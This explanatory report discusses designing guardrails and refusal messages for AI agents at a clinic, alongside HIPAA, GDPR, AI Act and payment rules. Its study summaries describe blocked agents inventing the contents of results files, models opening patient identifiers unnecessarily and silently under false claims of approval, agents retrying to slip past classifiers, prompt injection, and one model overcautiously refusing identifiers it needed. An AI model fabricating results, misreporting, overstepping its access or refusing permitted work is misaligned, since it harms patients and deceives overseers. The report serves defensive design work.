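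The second experiment found the same problem in a larger model. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with no intervention, after 2% when the failed call was deleted, and after 100% when the call was kept and a new message followed it. Most other models stopped about as often whether the failed call was deleted or kept. A host that deletes refused calls to shorten a long conversation may still be taking a risk, because the record of the refusal helps some models stop.

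Woo and colleagues then built the safer version into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately makes tools fail, this version raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on a benchmark of longer tasks.

The software had to infer the kind of error from its text and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. An alternative that was given the kind of each error did 16.8 to 18.5 points better still. This is encouraging for guardrails, because a host does not have to infer whether its own guardrail has refused a call.

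The last experiment is the closest to the clinic's problem. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write the results to a file, but in some runs the service refused access. The researchers ran six such tasks with each of two models:

| When the service refused access | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in which the agent reported the problem | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
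| Runs in which the agent wrote a results file | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Average requests to the service, Qwen3-8B | 7.7 | 1 |
| Average requests to the service, Qwen3-32B | 3.8 | 1 |

The agents never received any data, so they must have invented the contents of those five files. The sample is small and both models are modest by current standards, but the effect is large, and the note took almost no effort to add. A clinic agent that behaved like the agents without the note might write a lab summary for a record it was not allowed to open.

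### How often tasks succeed after a block

A block does not usually end the task if the agent can still do something useful. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials, and 52 of those still succeeded. It blocked at least one call in 131 of 1,368 retail trials, and 108 of those succeeded.

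Of the 246 blocked calls, 85 lacked a required check or the customer's confirmation, so the agent could look up the missing fact or ask the customer, and then try again. In other cases the correct result was to change nothing, for example when a customer wanted to cancel a ticket but the policy did not allow it. An agent that stopped after such a block could pass, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database.

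A comparison with unguarded agents suggests that the blocks often helped. In the 33 airline task-model pairs where FORGE blocked at least one call, average success was 38.6% without the guardrail and 69.7% with it. In the other 117 pairs, it was 84.8% with or without the guardrail. The gain at the shop was smaller, from 74.0% to 82.3%.

Agents succeeded after a block much less often on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. The researchers tested an agent built on an older model, GPT-4o, with two policies. One policy checked where each recipient or target came from. With no attack, the agent completed 36 of the 151 tasks in which this policy blocked something. The other policy refused nearly every consequential action once the agent had read untrusted material, and the agent completed only 10 of 287.

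Agents therefore recover best when the policy leaves them a permitted way to finish. A block delays the clinic's agent by a few minutes if it can ask a supervisor to verify an address. But if reading any outside email bars the agent from sending anything for the rest of the session, it cannot send the report, even with a perfect explanation of the block.

### Limits on repeated blocks

An agent that is blocked repeatedly is either stuck or trying to get around the policy, and a person should step in either way. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to respect the boundary and look for a safer way to do the task. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If it is running unattended, it ends the process.

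The limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in total catch different problems. At the 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks that Anthropic reported, an agent doing harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the mistakes were independent, but they often won't be. An agent that retries a harmless action may be blocked for the same mistaken reason each time, and the three-block limit brings in a person who can correct the mistake.

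Neither limit makes the classifier safe against repeated attempts. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real cases, an agent that made three independent attempts at a dangerous action would get at least one past the classifier about 43% of the time. This is a rough estimate because real attempts are not independent, but a host should probably count attempts at the same effect together, even if the agent words each call differently.

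The coding tool Cursor has a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Some of Cursor's business customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the explanation to the agent first, and the agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool without involving the user. About 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once.

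The 40% and 7% figures can't be compared directly because one counts actions and the other counts chats, and many actions never reach the classifier. A low interruption rate also doesn't show that the agents' alternatives were acceptable. Cursor would need to check a sample of what agents did after being blocked, and it has not published such a check.

Inconsistent verdicts also encourage repetition. Gomes and McPeak give the example of a test case that received six approvals and four blocks in ten runs. An agent that repeated such a call after a block would get it through 60% of the time. Cursor reruns its test cases to find unstable ones and clarifies its instructions. A host could also store each refusal and return it for an identical call until a person clears it or the facts change.

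### What a refusal message should contain

Like the clinic's sample record, the message to the agent should state that policy stopped the call, that the tool did not run, and who can resolve the block. To help the agent choose its next action, the message should also state how far the refusal extends and what the agent may do instead. "Email 4817 was blocked" leaves open whether the agent may use the patient portal, so the message should say that the effect is forbidden, not just the call.

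*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tried another tool less often after a stated denial than after a fault, but that advice on how to continue reduced this difference in most of them. Any next step suggested in a refusal should therefore be one that the policy permits, and the person who maintains the policy should approve it.

FORGE's messages include a good example and a questionable one. When an agent tried to email sensitive data after reading an untrusted document, the message stated both facts and told the agent not to email outside addresses. In another test, agents needed approval to query a drug database, and the message told them to keep requesting it until they got it. The test was meant to check whether agents could follow several steps, and they reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. At the clinic, the same instruction would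 have the agent keep asking a supervisor until she gave in.

For the unverified address, the clinic's host could write:

> Clinic policy blocked email 4817. Nothing was sent. Staff have not verified this recipient's address. Do not send the report to this address by any route. You may ask the front-desk supervisor to verify it. Tell the receptionist that the report has not gone out.

If the mail server had timed out instead, the message should be clearly different:

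> Clinic policy allows email 4817, but the mail server stopped responding. The email may or may not have been sent. Check the sent folder before you try again.

The results with the Llama models suggest that the host should leave the refused call in the conversation and put its message after the call. The host should also keep using the guardrail, since even a clear message does not guarantee that the agent will comply.

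### What the user should be told

The receptionist needs to know whether the report went out, why not, and what she can do about it. She does not need the rule number or the error code. The agent's reply should differ with the cause:

| What happened | A suitable reply |
|---|---|
| The guardrail blocked the email | "I haven't sent the report. Clinic policy requires a verified address, and staff haven't verified this one. The front-desk supervisor can do that." |
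| The mail server is down, and nothing was sent | "I haven't sent the report because the mail server is down. The policy allows me to share it through the patient portal. Shall I do that?" |
| The mail server timed out, and the sent folder is unavailable | "I don't know whether the report went out. Please check with the recipient before anyone sends it again." |
| The guardrail gave no verdict | "I haven't sent the report because the address check isn't working. The address may be fine, but IT has to repair the check first." |
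| The guardrail blocked one email in a batch of ten | "I sent nine of the ten reports. I haven't sent the last one, because staff haven't verified its address." |

The last reply is the easiest to get wrong, because "I've sent the reports" is nearly true. An agent should also mention any substitute it used. If it shared a report through the portal after the email failed, the receptionist may need to tell the specialist where to look.

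The agent's own account is not enough for important work, because some agents in the tests invented results after a refusal. The host logs which calls ran, so it can show the receptionist a short status line, such as "9 sent, 1 blocked", next to the agent's message.

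## How US health privacy law shapes guardrails

The difference between a blocked email and a failed one also matters legally at a US clinic. HIPAA, the health privacy law, determines much of what the clinic's guardrail must block, but it requires the clinic to release some records and to keep records available to the people treating patients. Separate federal rules on information blocking penalise some refusals to share.

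### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA's rules apply mainly to covered entities. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines these in *§ 160.103 Definitions* as health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers who send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. The clinic is a covered entity if it bills insurers electronically.

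The rules protect information about a patient's past, present or future health, care or payments, in any form, if it identifies the patient or someone could reasonably use it to do so. A message that Ms Lee has an appointment on Tuesday is therefore protected, and a guardrail that searches emails only for diagnoses would miss it. The guardrail's own log is probably protected too if it records which patient's report the agent tried to send.

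A company becomes a business associate when it creates, receives, stores or transmits protected health information on a covered entity's behalf, for work such as billing or data analysis. An AI supplier is normally a business associate if a clinic's agent sends patient data to a model on the supplier's servers. If the clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computers and the supplier receives no patient data, the supplier is not a business associate merely because it made the model.

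A company that supplies the guardrail can also be a business associate. If a hosted classifier reads each proposed email, its operator receives the lab reports, including those in emails it blocks. A cloud company that stores the data for the operator is also a business associate. The clinic needs a written contract with the operator before it sends any data, and the operator needs one with the cloud company. The cardiologist who receives a report to treat the patient is not a business associate, so the clinic needs no such contract with her.

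### Turning the law into checks

HIPAA's Privacy Rule works like a default-deny policy. Its general provisions in the eCFR bar a covered entity from using or disclosing protected health information unless the rule permits or requires it. The main permitted purposes are treatment, payment and health care operations, such as quality reviews. Many other disclosures need the patient's written authorisation.

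The table turns the main provisions of the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule, which covers electronic records, into checks on the clinic's agent.

| Provision | What a rule can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Whether the chart contains an open referral to this recipient | Whether an unusual request counts as treatment, payment or operations |
| Patient authorisation | Whether a current form on file names this recipient and these records | Whether an ambiguous form covers the request |
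| Requester's identity | Whether staff have verified the address | Whether a stranger's proof of authority is good enough |
| Minimum necessary | Whether the records are in the categories listed for this role or routine request | How much to release for an unusual request |
| De-identification | Whether specified fields and number formats are gone | Whether anything left could identify the patient |
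| Access control | Whether the agent's account has rights to this record | Which rights the agent should have |
| Audit controls | Whether the host recorded the call | Whether a pattern of calls is suspicious |
| Business associate contract | Whether a current contract covers the supplier | Whether its assurances are adequate |

Purpose is the hardest of these to check because a guardrail can't observe it directly. In common cases, the clinic can use indirect evidence. The legal definition of treatment includes consultations and referrals between providers, so an open referral to a cardiologist is good evidence that sending her blood test results is treatment.

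A guardrail sometimes can't determine from an email and the clinic's records whether the email needs the patient's authorisation. For example, a prescription refill reminder is not marketing if any payment the clinic receives for sending it is reasonably related to the cost of doing so. If a drug company pays much more than that, the same email may be marketing, which generally requires authorisation.

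Translating the regulation into rules mechanically is also risky. In June 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down a ban on disclosing records for certain investigations into lawful reproductive health care, but the online text still contained the ban in July 2026. A compiler that turned each clause into a rule would have enforced it.

### The minimum necessary standard

The clinic must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This does not require a separate decision about every record. eCFR's *§ 164.514 Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out three procedures:

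- **Internal use.** The clinic identifies which classes of staff need which categories of information, then limits their access accordingly.
- **Routine disclosures.** The clinic writes a standard protocol for each kind.
- **Other disclosures.** The clinic writes criteria and reviews each request individually.

The first two suit a rule-based guardrail, while individual review resembles an escalate verdict. The standard requires a specific justification for using or releasing a whole medical record.

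The standard does not apply when the clinic discloses information to another provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for treatment. It also does not apply to disclosures to the patient or to those the patient has authorised.

The treatment exception does not mention a clinic's internal use of its own records. However, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lets hospitals open the entire record, as needed, to doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment. The hospital does not have to review each use.

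Three requests for the same patient's chart show how the standard works:

1. A cardiologist who is treating the patient asks for the whole chart. The standard does not apply, so the guardrail can allow the email once it has confirmed the referral and the address.
2. An insurer asks for evidence to support a claim for one blood test. This is a routine payment request, so a rule can limit the attachment to that test.
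3. An accreditation body asks for an unusual selection of records. Somebody has to compare the request with the clinic's criteria, so the guardrail should escalate it.

If a rule always removed information "to comply with HIPAA," the cardiologist in the first request might receive a chart that lacks the drug she needs to know about, even though the law does not require the removal.

### Identifiers that agents open but never show

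An institution can choose a stricter standard for agents than the law sets for staff. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested one such standard, which lets an agent open a patient's identifiers only if the current task needs them. The paper presents this as a rule an institution might adopt, not as a legal test.

The agents worked with records of 100 invented patients and had three tools. Two returned clinical information and lab results without identifiers. The third returned ten kinds of identifier, including the patient's name, address and passport number. The model had instructions in that tool's description to call it only when a task explicitly required identifiers.

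Five tasks, such as assessing kidney function or checking for drug interactions, did not need identifiers, while four others, such as looking up a record number, did. The researchers varied the instructions in the system prompt and worded the user's request in seven ways. Some wordings were plain, while others told the agent to ignore privacy rules or claimed that someone had approved every tool call.

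Every identifier in the records was a unique invented value, so the researchers could search for it in the agent's final answer. They used the term "silent access" for cases where an agent opened the identifiers but included none in its answer. The table gives the rates on the five tasks that needed no identifiers. It combines results from three system prompts, one with no privacy instruction, one with a short instruction and one with a formal policy.

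| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them silently |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

For the first three models, a check of the final answer would have missed about half of the unnecessary access. A good answer about kidney function would not mention a passport number, even if the agent had read one. The missed access can still matter legally, because under eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, unpermitted access that compromises privacy can be a breach even if nobody discloses anything.

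These rates depend heavily on the mix of requests, so they are not estimates for everyday work. The first three models opened identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with plain requests, but in 43% to 76% when the user claimed that every tool call had approval. Under the formal policy, all the remaining silent access came from requests that overrode the policy or claimed approval. System prompt instructions also matter. GPT-5.5 opened identifiers in 20.9% of trials when instructed to gather everything.

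Unnecessary access did not clearly make answers more complete. But a model can also be too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, but with the short privacy instruction it failed to open them in 15.4% of trials where the task required it.

Lee and colleagues then tested guardrails on 5,188 calls to the identifier tool that DeepSeek had proposed under the formal policy. Of these, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were necessary.

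| Guardrail | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek judging its own calls | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judging them | 0 | 22 |
| A rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

The rule scored perfectly because it used the same labels that the researchers used to mark the answers. The researchers also gave the two models the criterion behind those labels. The test therefore shows that a guardrail can apply a clear standard of necessity, but not that it could work one out. The test did not cover prompt injection or what agents do after a refusal.

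The clinic could apply the rule when it knows an agent's task in advance. An agent that only summarises lab trends doesn't need the identifier tool, but one that sends reports needs the patient's name and the recipient's address. Separating names from clinical details is harder in doctors' notes, which often mix the two.

### Removing identifiers

The Privacy Rule does not cover information that no longer identifies anyone, so a guardrail could let the agent share it more freely. The clinic can de-identify information in two ways. A qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small, or the clinic can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could still identify the patient.

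A rule can handle some items on the list exactly. It can delete phone numbers, reduce dates to the year and replace ages over 89 with "90 or older". It can shorten a zip code to its first three digits, or replace it with 000 if the area sharing those three digits has 20,000 or fewer people.

Names in a doctor's notes are harder to block because the guardrail has to recognise them first. The last item on HIPAA's list of identifiers, any other unique identifying characteristic, requires judgement. A note about "the town's only female fire chief" contains no name or number, but many readers would know who she is.

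### Access rights for software

The Security Rule already provides for agents in general terms. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* requires systems that hold electronic patient records to allow access only to people or "software programs" that have been granted access rights. The clinic should therefore decide what its agent may open, just as it does for a receptionist.

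The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user, so that the clinic can track who did what. If the agent logs in with the receptionist's account, the log will show the agent's actions as hers. Giving the agent its own account avoids this, and the host can also record whose request the agent was handling.

The audit provisions require the clinic to record activity in these systems and review the records regularly. A log of refusals alone would not be enough, because unnecessary access usually appears as an allowed call. In Lee and colleagues' study, the useful record was the call to the identifier tool, along with the agent's task at the time.

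The Security Rule lets each organisation choose measures that are reasonable for its size, costs and risks, so it does not prescribe a particular guardrail. Some specifications are mandatory, such as an emergency access procedure. Others, such as encryption, are "addressable", which means that an organisation must adopt them if they are reasonable in its situation. If they are not, it must document why and use a reasonable alternative if there is one.

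### When a blocked attempt is a security incident

The Security Rule defines a security incident as attempted or successful unauthorised access, use, disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or interference with a system's operations. If a prompt injection leads the agent to try to email a patient's report to a stranger and the guardrail blocks the email, the clinic may still have had a security incident, because the definition includes failed attempts.

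The clinic must respond to known or suspected incidents, limit their harm as far as practicable, and document what happened. A business associate must report to the clinic any incident it becomes aware of. The supplier of a hosted guardrail might therefore have to report attempts that its product stopped.

A block is not always an incident, because the receptionist may have mistyped a verified address or the guardrail may have misclassified a legitimate request. Somebody has to decide whether the attempt was unauthorised, and that person needs an accurate record of why the call did not run.

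| What happened | What the clinic should consider |
|---|---|
| The guardrail correctly blocked an email to a stranger | Whether the attempt was a security incident |
| The guardrail mistakenly blocked a clinician | How to restore access and correct the rule |
| The guardrail crashed and the host failed closed | How staff can reach urgent records, and whether an attacker caused the crash |
| The mail server failed | How to send urgent reports another way |
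| The guardrail let a report go to a stranger | Whether this was a breach that requires notifying the patient |

If the host reports a guardrail malfunction as a refusal, the privacy officer might investigate an incident that never occurred. If it reports genuine refusals as "service unavailable", an attacker could try repeatedly without anyone opening an incident.

### Emergency access

A guardrail that wrongly refuses a clinician can also put the clinic out of compliance. The Security Rule requires the clinic to ensure that electronic patient records are available as well as confidential, and it defines availability as being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised person. If a classifier misjudges a doctor's request and blocks access to a patient's allergies, that information is not available under this definition.

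The rule also requires a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass". At the clinic, it could work as follows:

1. A doctor logs in with her own account and declares an emergency.
2. The system opens the records needed for this patient without waiting for approval.
3. It records who used the procedure, the reason given and what she opened.
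4. The privacy officer reviews the access afterwards.

The agent should not be able to start this procedure itself, because an attacker could write "this is an emergency" in an email. Lee and colleagues found that false claims of approval were especially effective at getting models to open identifiers. The doctor should make the declaration through her login, where a program can verify it. The declaration should open only the records she needs and should not let the agent email them to unverified addresses.

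The emergency access procedure has to work even when the guardrail is down. An emergency button that relies on the guardrail to grant an exception would fail along with it, so the doctor needs a separate way into the record system, with its own log.

Lee and colleagues recommend a similar override for denied calls, with a record of who approved it. They argue that people may look for ways around a hard block if they have no legitimate way to challenge it.

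### Information blocking

Federal information-blocking rules, which stem from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, are another reason to avoid mistaken refusals. They cover health care providers, developers of certified health software, and networks that exchange records. These organisations may not engage in practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or an exception covers it.

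The exceptions distinguish refusals from outages. The table applies them to the clinic as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Why the record did not go out | Exception that may apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires an authorisation that the clinic does not have | Privacy | The clinic applies a tailored and consistent written policy, or documents its reason for each case |
| The patient asked the clinic not to share it | Privacy | The clinic did not improperly encourage the request |
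| Sending it would create a security risk | Security | The restriction fits the specific risk and applies consistently |
| The system is down for maintenance | Health IT performance | The outage lasts no longer than necessary |
| A disaster or internet outage prevented the exchange | Infeasibility | The clinic explains the reason in writing within ten business days |

A clinic that cannot tell a refusal from an outage can't show which exception it relied on. The privacy exception requires a reason connected to a legal requirement or to the patient's wishes, and "error: message not sent" gives no such reason. The performance exception would not cover a permanent rule that the software reports as downtime.

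The clinic's own consent rule could be a problem because it blocks any lab report if the patient has not consented, while HIPAA generally allows one provider to send records to another for treatment without the patient's written authorisation. If no state law requires consent either, the privacy exception may not protect the clinic if it refuses to send the report to the cardiologist. The rule about verified addresses has a firmer basis, because HIPAA requires the clinic to verify the identity and authority of people who request records if it does not already know them.

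No exception clearly covers a mistaken block. However, a health care provider violates the rules only if it knows that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with sharing. A single unnoticed mistake is unlikely to meet that standard, but keeping a faulty rule after several doctors complained would be much harder to defend.

In December 2025, HHS proposed to clarify that "access" and "use" include automated means, including autonomous AI systems. Under that wording, a clinic that blocked every request from a patient's own AI agent would probably need an exception to justify it. The clinic should check whether this change has taken effect before writing a rule against automated requests.

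### A proposed architecture for HIPAA compliance

Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, combine several of these checks in one design. A request passes through five steps:

1. Software between the user and the model records the user's role, the patient's consent status and how many items of protected information the session has opened.
2. A policy program checks the user's role, the sensitivity of the data, the action and circumstances such as the time. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the program also checks for a current business associate contract.
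3. If the program allows the request, pattern matching removes structured identifiers such as social security numbers, and a small language model removes names and other details from free text.
4. The main model produces its answer, and the software removes identifiers again.
5. An audit program stores the original and redacted answers, and keeps a tamper-evident record of each decision.

The design also limits how much a session can reveal in total. Each item has a sensitivity rating from 1 to 5. The system adds up the ratings of the items opened and multiplies the sum by the number of times the user accessed such information. The session ends if the result exceeds 20 for a cardiologist or 10 for a billing clerk.

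This limit looks too strict for treatment. A cardiologist who opens three items rated 3 scores (3 + 3 + 3) × 3 = 27, so the system would end her session. One example policy lets cardiologists read records only between 8:00 and 18:00. The paper describes no emergency procedure, although the Security Rule requires one.

The redaction can also remove too much. In the paper's example, "John Smith, 55, diagnosed with NSCLC in 2022" loses the name, age, cancer diagnosis and year, which leaves little that a doctor could use. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers would normally require removing only the name.

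Neupane and colleagues tested redaction on 500 hospital notes in which a language model had filled in missing identifiers with invented ones. Pattern matching alone found 67.3% of the 2,350 items, and the combined method found 97.6%. That implies about 56 missed items, but the paper lists only three as "residual" and doesn't explain the difference.

The list method requires removing every listed identifier, so a single missed name can mean the data is not de-identified. The paper treats its language model as satisfying the expert method, but a high score on invented identifiers does not replace the required risk assessment, which a qualified person must perform and document.

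The policy program made the right decision on 99.1% of 200 simulated requests, in an average of 12 milliseconds. This implies about two errors, but the paper does not report whether the program exposed a record or refused a legitimate user, which would raise different legal problems.

These results suggest that the parts can run quickly and that combining two redaction methods works better than using either alone. However, the evaluation did not include an agent choosing its own tool calls, attacks on such an agent, or clinicians at work. It therefore provides little evidence that a hospital using the design would comply with HIPAA.

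### Recent and pending changes

The Security Rule may eventually become more specific. In January 2025, HHS proposed a revision that would, among other changes, require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), a November post by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, reports that HHS has removed the final rule from its current regulatory agenda. The group expects a delay until at least July 2027. The existing requirements on access control and audit records therefore still apply. Their text, in the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, dates from 2003 and last changed in 2013.

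According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), the November 2026 revision of the Privacy Rule sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients access to their records, provides for free transfers to personal health apps, and addresses sharing with social services. If the clinic's guardrail escalates a patient's request for records, someone has to review it soon enough to meet the deadline.

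The clinic should also compare its minimum necessary rules with the new rule. The original proposal, from nearly six years earlier, would have exempted some care coordination by providers and health plans from that standard. A guardrail built from the mid-2026 regulations might restrict disclosures that the new rule allows.

Official guidance on agents has lagged behind their use. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), a paper by a security executive at a health technology company, found that as of March, regulators had published no guidance on the specific security requirements for autonomous agents in health care. HHS's guidance on the minimum necessary standard dates from 2002 and 2003 and discusses doctors, nurses and other staff, so a clinic has to decide for itself which of its staff's access rights to give an agent.

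## Rules on personal data, payments and trading

If the clinic opened a branch in Dublin, EU data protection law would apply to the patient records there. The card industry's security standard applies to the clinic once it accepts card payments. A US rule for stockbrokers goes further by requiring automated checks on orders. These rules differ in what a guardrail must block, what must go to a person, what the organisation must record, and what must happen when the control fails.

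### Data minimisation and health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its data minimisation principle, in Article 5, allows an organisation to process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Unlike the minimum necessary standard in US health privacy law, the principle has no exception for treatment. If a cardiologist asks the Dublin branch for a patient's whole chart, someone has to consider how much of it she needs, though in a complicated case she may need all of it.

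Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or medical care under a professional bound by secrecy. The organisation also needs one of the general legal grounds that the GDPR requires for any personal data. A guardrail that blocked every report without the patient's consent would be stricter than the GDPR, because the exception for medical care can cover a referral. A rule can check for an open referral and a verified recipient, but it can't check whether each page of the chart is necessary.

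Health data can also be hard to recognise. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine contains health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. A pharmacy's AI agent that sends a courier the customer's name and the product therefore discloses health data.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the only permitted grounds are explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

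Most of what the clinic's agent does, such as emailing a report, is probably not a decision of this kind. But if the Dublin branch let the agent turn patients away when appointments were scarce, it would need explicit consent, a suitable law, or a member of staff who makes the decision. This is because EU guidance counts decisions that affect access to health services as significant. A guardrail could ensure that staff make the decision by escalating every refusal to them.

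Escalation helps only if the person makes the decision. The same guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the result, and excludes token involvement. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a receptionist who clicks through dozens of proposed refusals may not provide the human involvement the law requires. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when lenders drew strongly on it, even though the lenders made the final decision.

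The rules on automated decisions may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities said the changes to Article 22 needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop those changes.

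The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had a position too. Until both institutions agree on a text, the existing GDPR applies.

### Breaches and lost access

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of data, or to unauthorised access. An email that a guardrail blocks discloses no data, so it is not a breach. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the blocked attempt could still be a security incident.

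If the email had reached a stranger, the branch would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would have to document the breach either way.

A guardrail that fails closed can cause a personal data breach without disclosing any data. In its guidance, the European Data Protection Board counts a temporary loss of access as a breach and gives the example of a hospital that cannot reach critical patient data. If a crashed guardrail kept Dublin's doctors from seeing allergy records for two hours, the branch would probably have to document the outage and consider notifying the authority. Logging the blocked requests as policy refusals would hide the outage.

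### Logging, oversight and robustness in the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify because of its use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or deciding who is eligible for public health care. It can also qualify because it is part of a regulated product, as in some medical devices. An agent that only emails reports and books appointments would probably not be high-risk.

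Three of these duties matter most for guardrails, and the first is logging. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and it does not require a reason for each refused action. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

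Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a guardrail that sends a few risky calls to a person for approval could form part of the oversight. But an approval queue would not be enough without a way to stop the agent.

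Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures but does not specify whether a guardrail should fail open or closed, which depends on the use. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, ties all these requirements to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

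### What applies in the EU now

These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR duties on minimisation, health data, automated decisions and breaches | In force since May 2018 |
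| AI Act bans on certain practices | In force since February 2025, with new bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for uses listed as high-risk, such as emergency triage | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

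Data protection law still applies during the postponement. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on using personal data. An agent that sorts emergency patients in Dublin may therefore have no logging duty under the AI Act until the end of 2027, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to its decisions.

High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are subject to the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

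### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Card companies and banks enforce it mainly through contracts. The requirements described here come from version 4.0.1, published in June 2024. Its last deferred requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

The standard requires organisations to limit access to card data to those who need it for their work. Authorised staff must approve access rights, and the access control system must deny all access by default. Accounts used by software should also have only the privileges they need. If the clinic's agent answers billing questions, it might have access to the last four digits of a card but not the full number.

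Default deny doesn't cover a crash of the program that checks permissions, and PCI DSS has separate requirements for that:

| | Refused access attempt | Failure of a critical security control |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The agent asks for a full card number and the access control system refuses | The access control system crashes |
| **What the organisation must do** | Log the attempt, with the account, time, outcome and resource concerned | Detect the failure, alert staff and respond promptly |
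| **Follow-up** | Review the logs at least daily, using automated tools | Restore the control, document how long it failed and why, and deal with any security problems that arose meanwhile |
| **Purpose** | To spot misuse or an attack | To restore protection and prevent another failure |

If the clinic relies on its guardrail to control access to card data, the guardrail would probably count as a critical control. The clinic would then have to document an outage, but could fail to do so if the host reported a crash as a series of refusals.

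The standard also requires organisations to keep audit logs for at least a year, with the latest three months immediately available. The clinic should keep card numbers out of those logs, because copying them there would create another store of card data to protect.

### Orders that must not reach the market

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to use something very close to a policy guardrail. The SEC announced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their access. It also covers some operators of alternative trading systems.

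These brokers need automated checks that reject certain orders before they enter the market. The checks must prevent orders that:

- would push a customer or the broker over a preset limit on credit or capital
- have a price or size outside set ranges, or appear to be duplicates
- break a regulatory requirement that applies before an order, or involve a security that the customer may not trade

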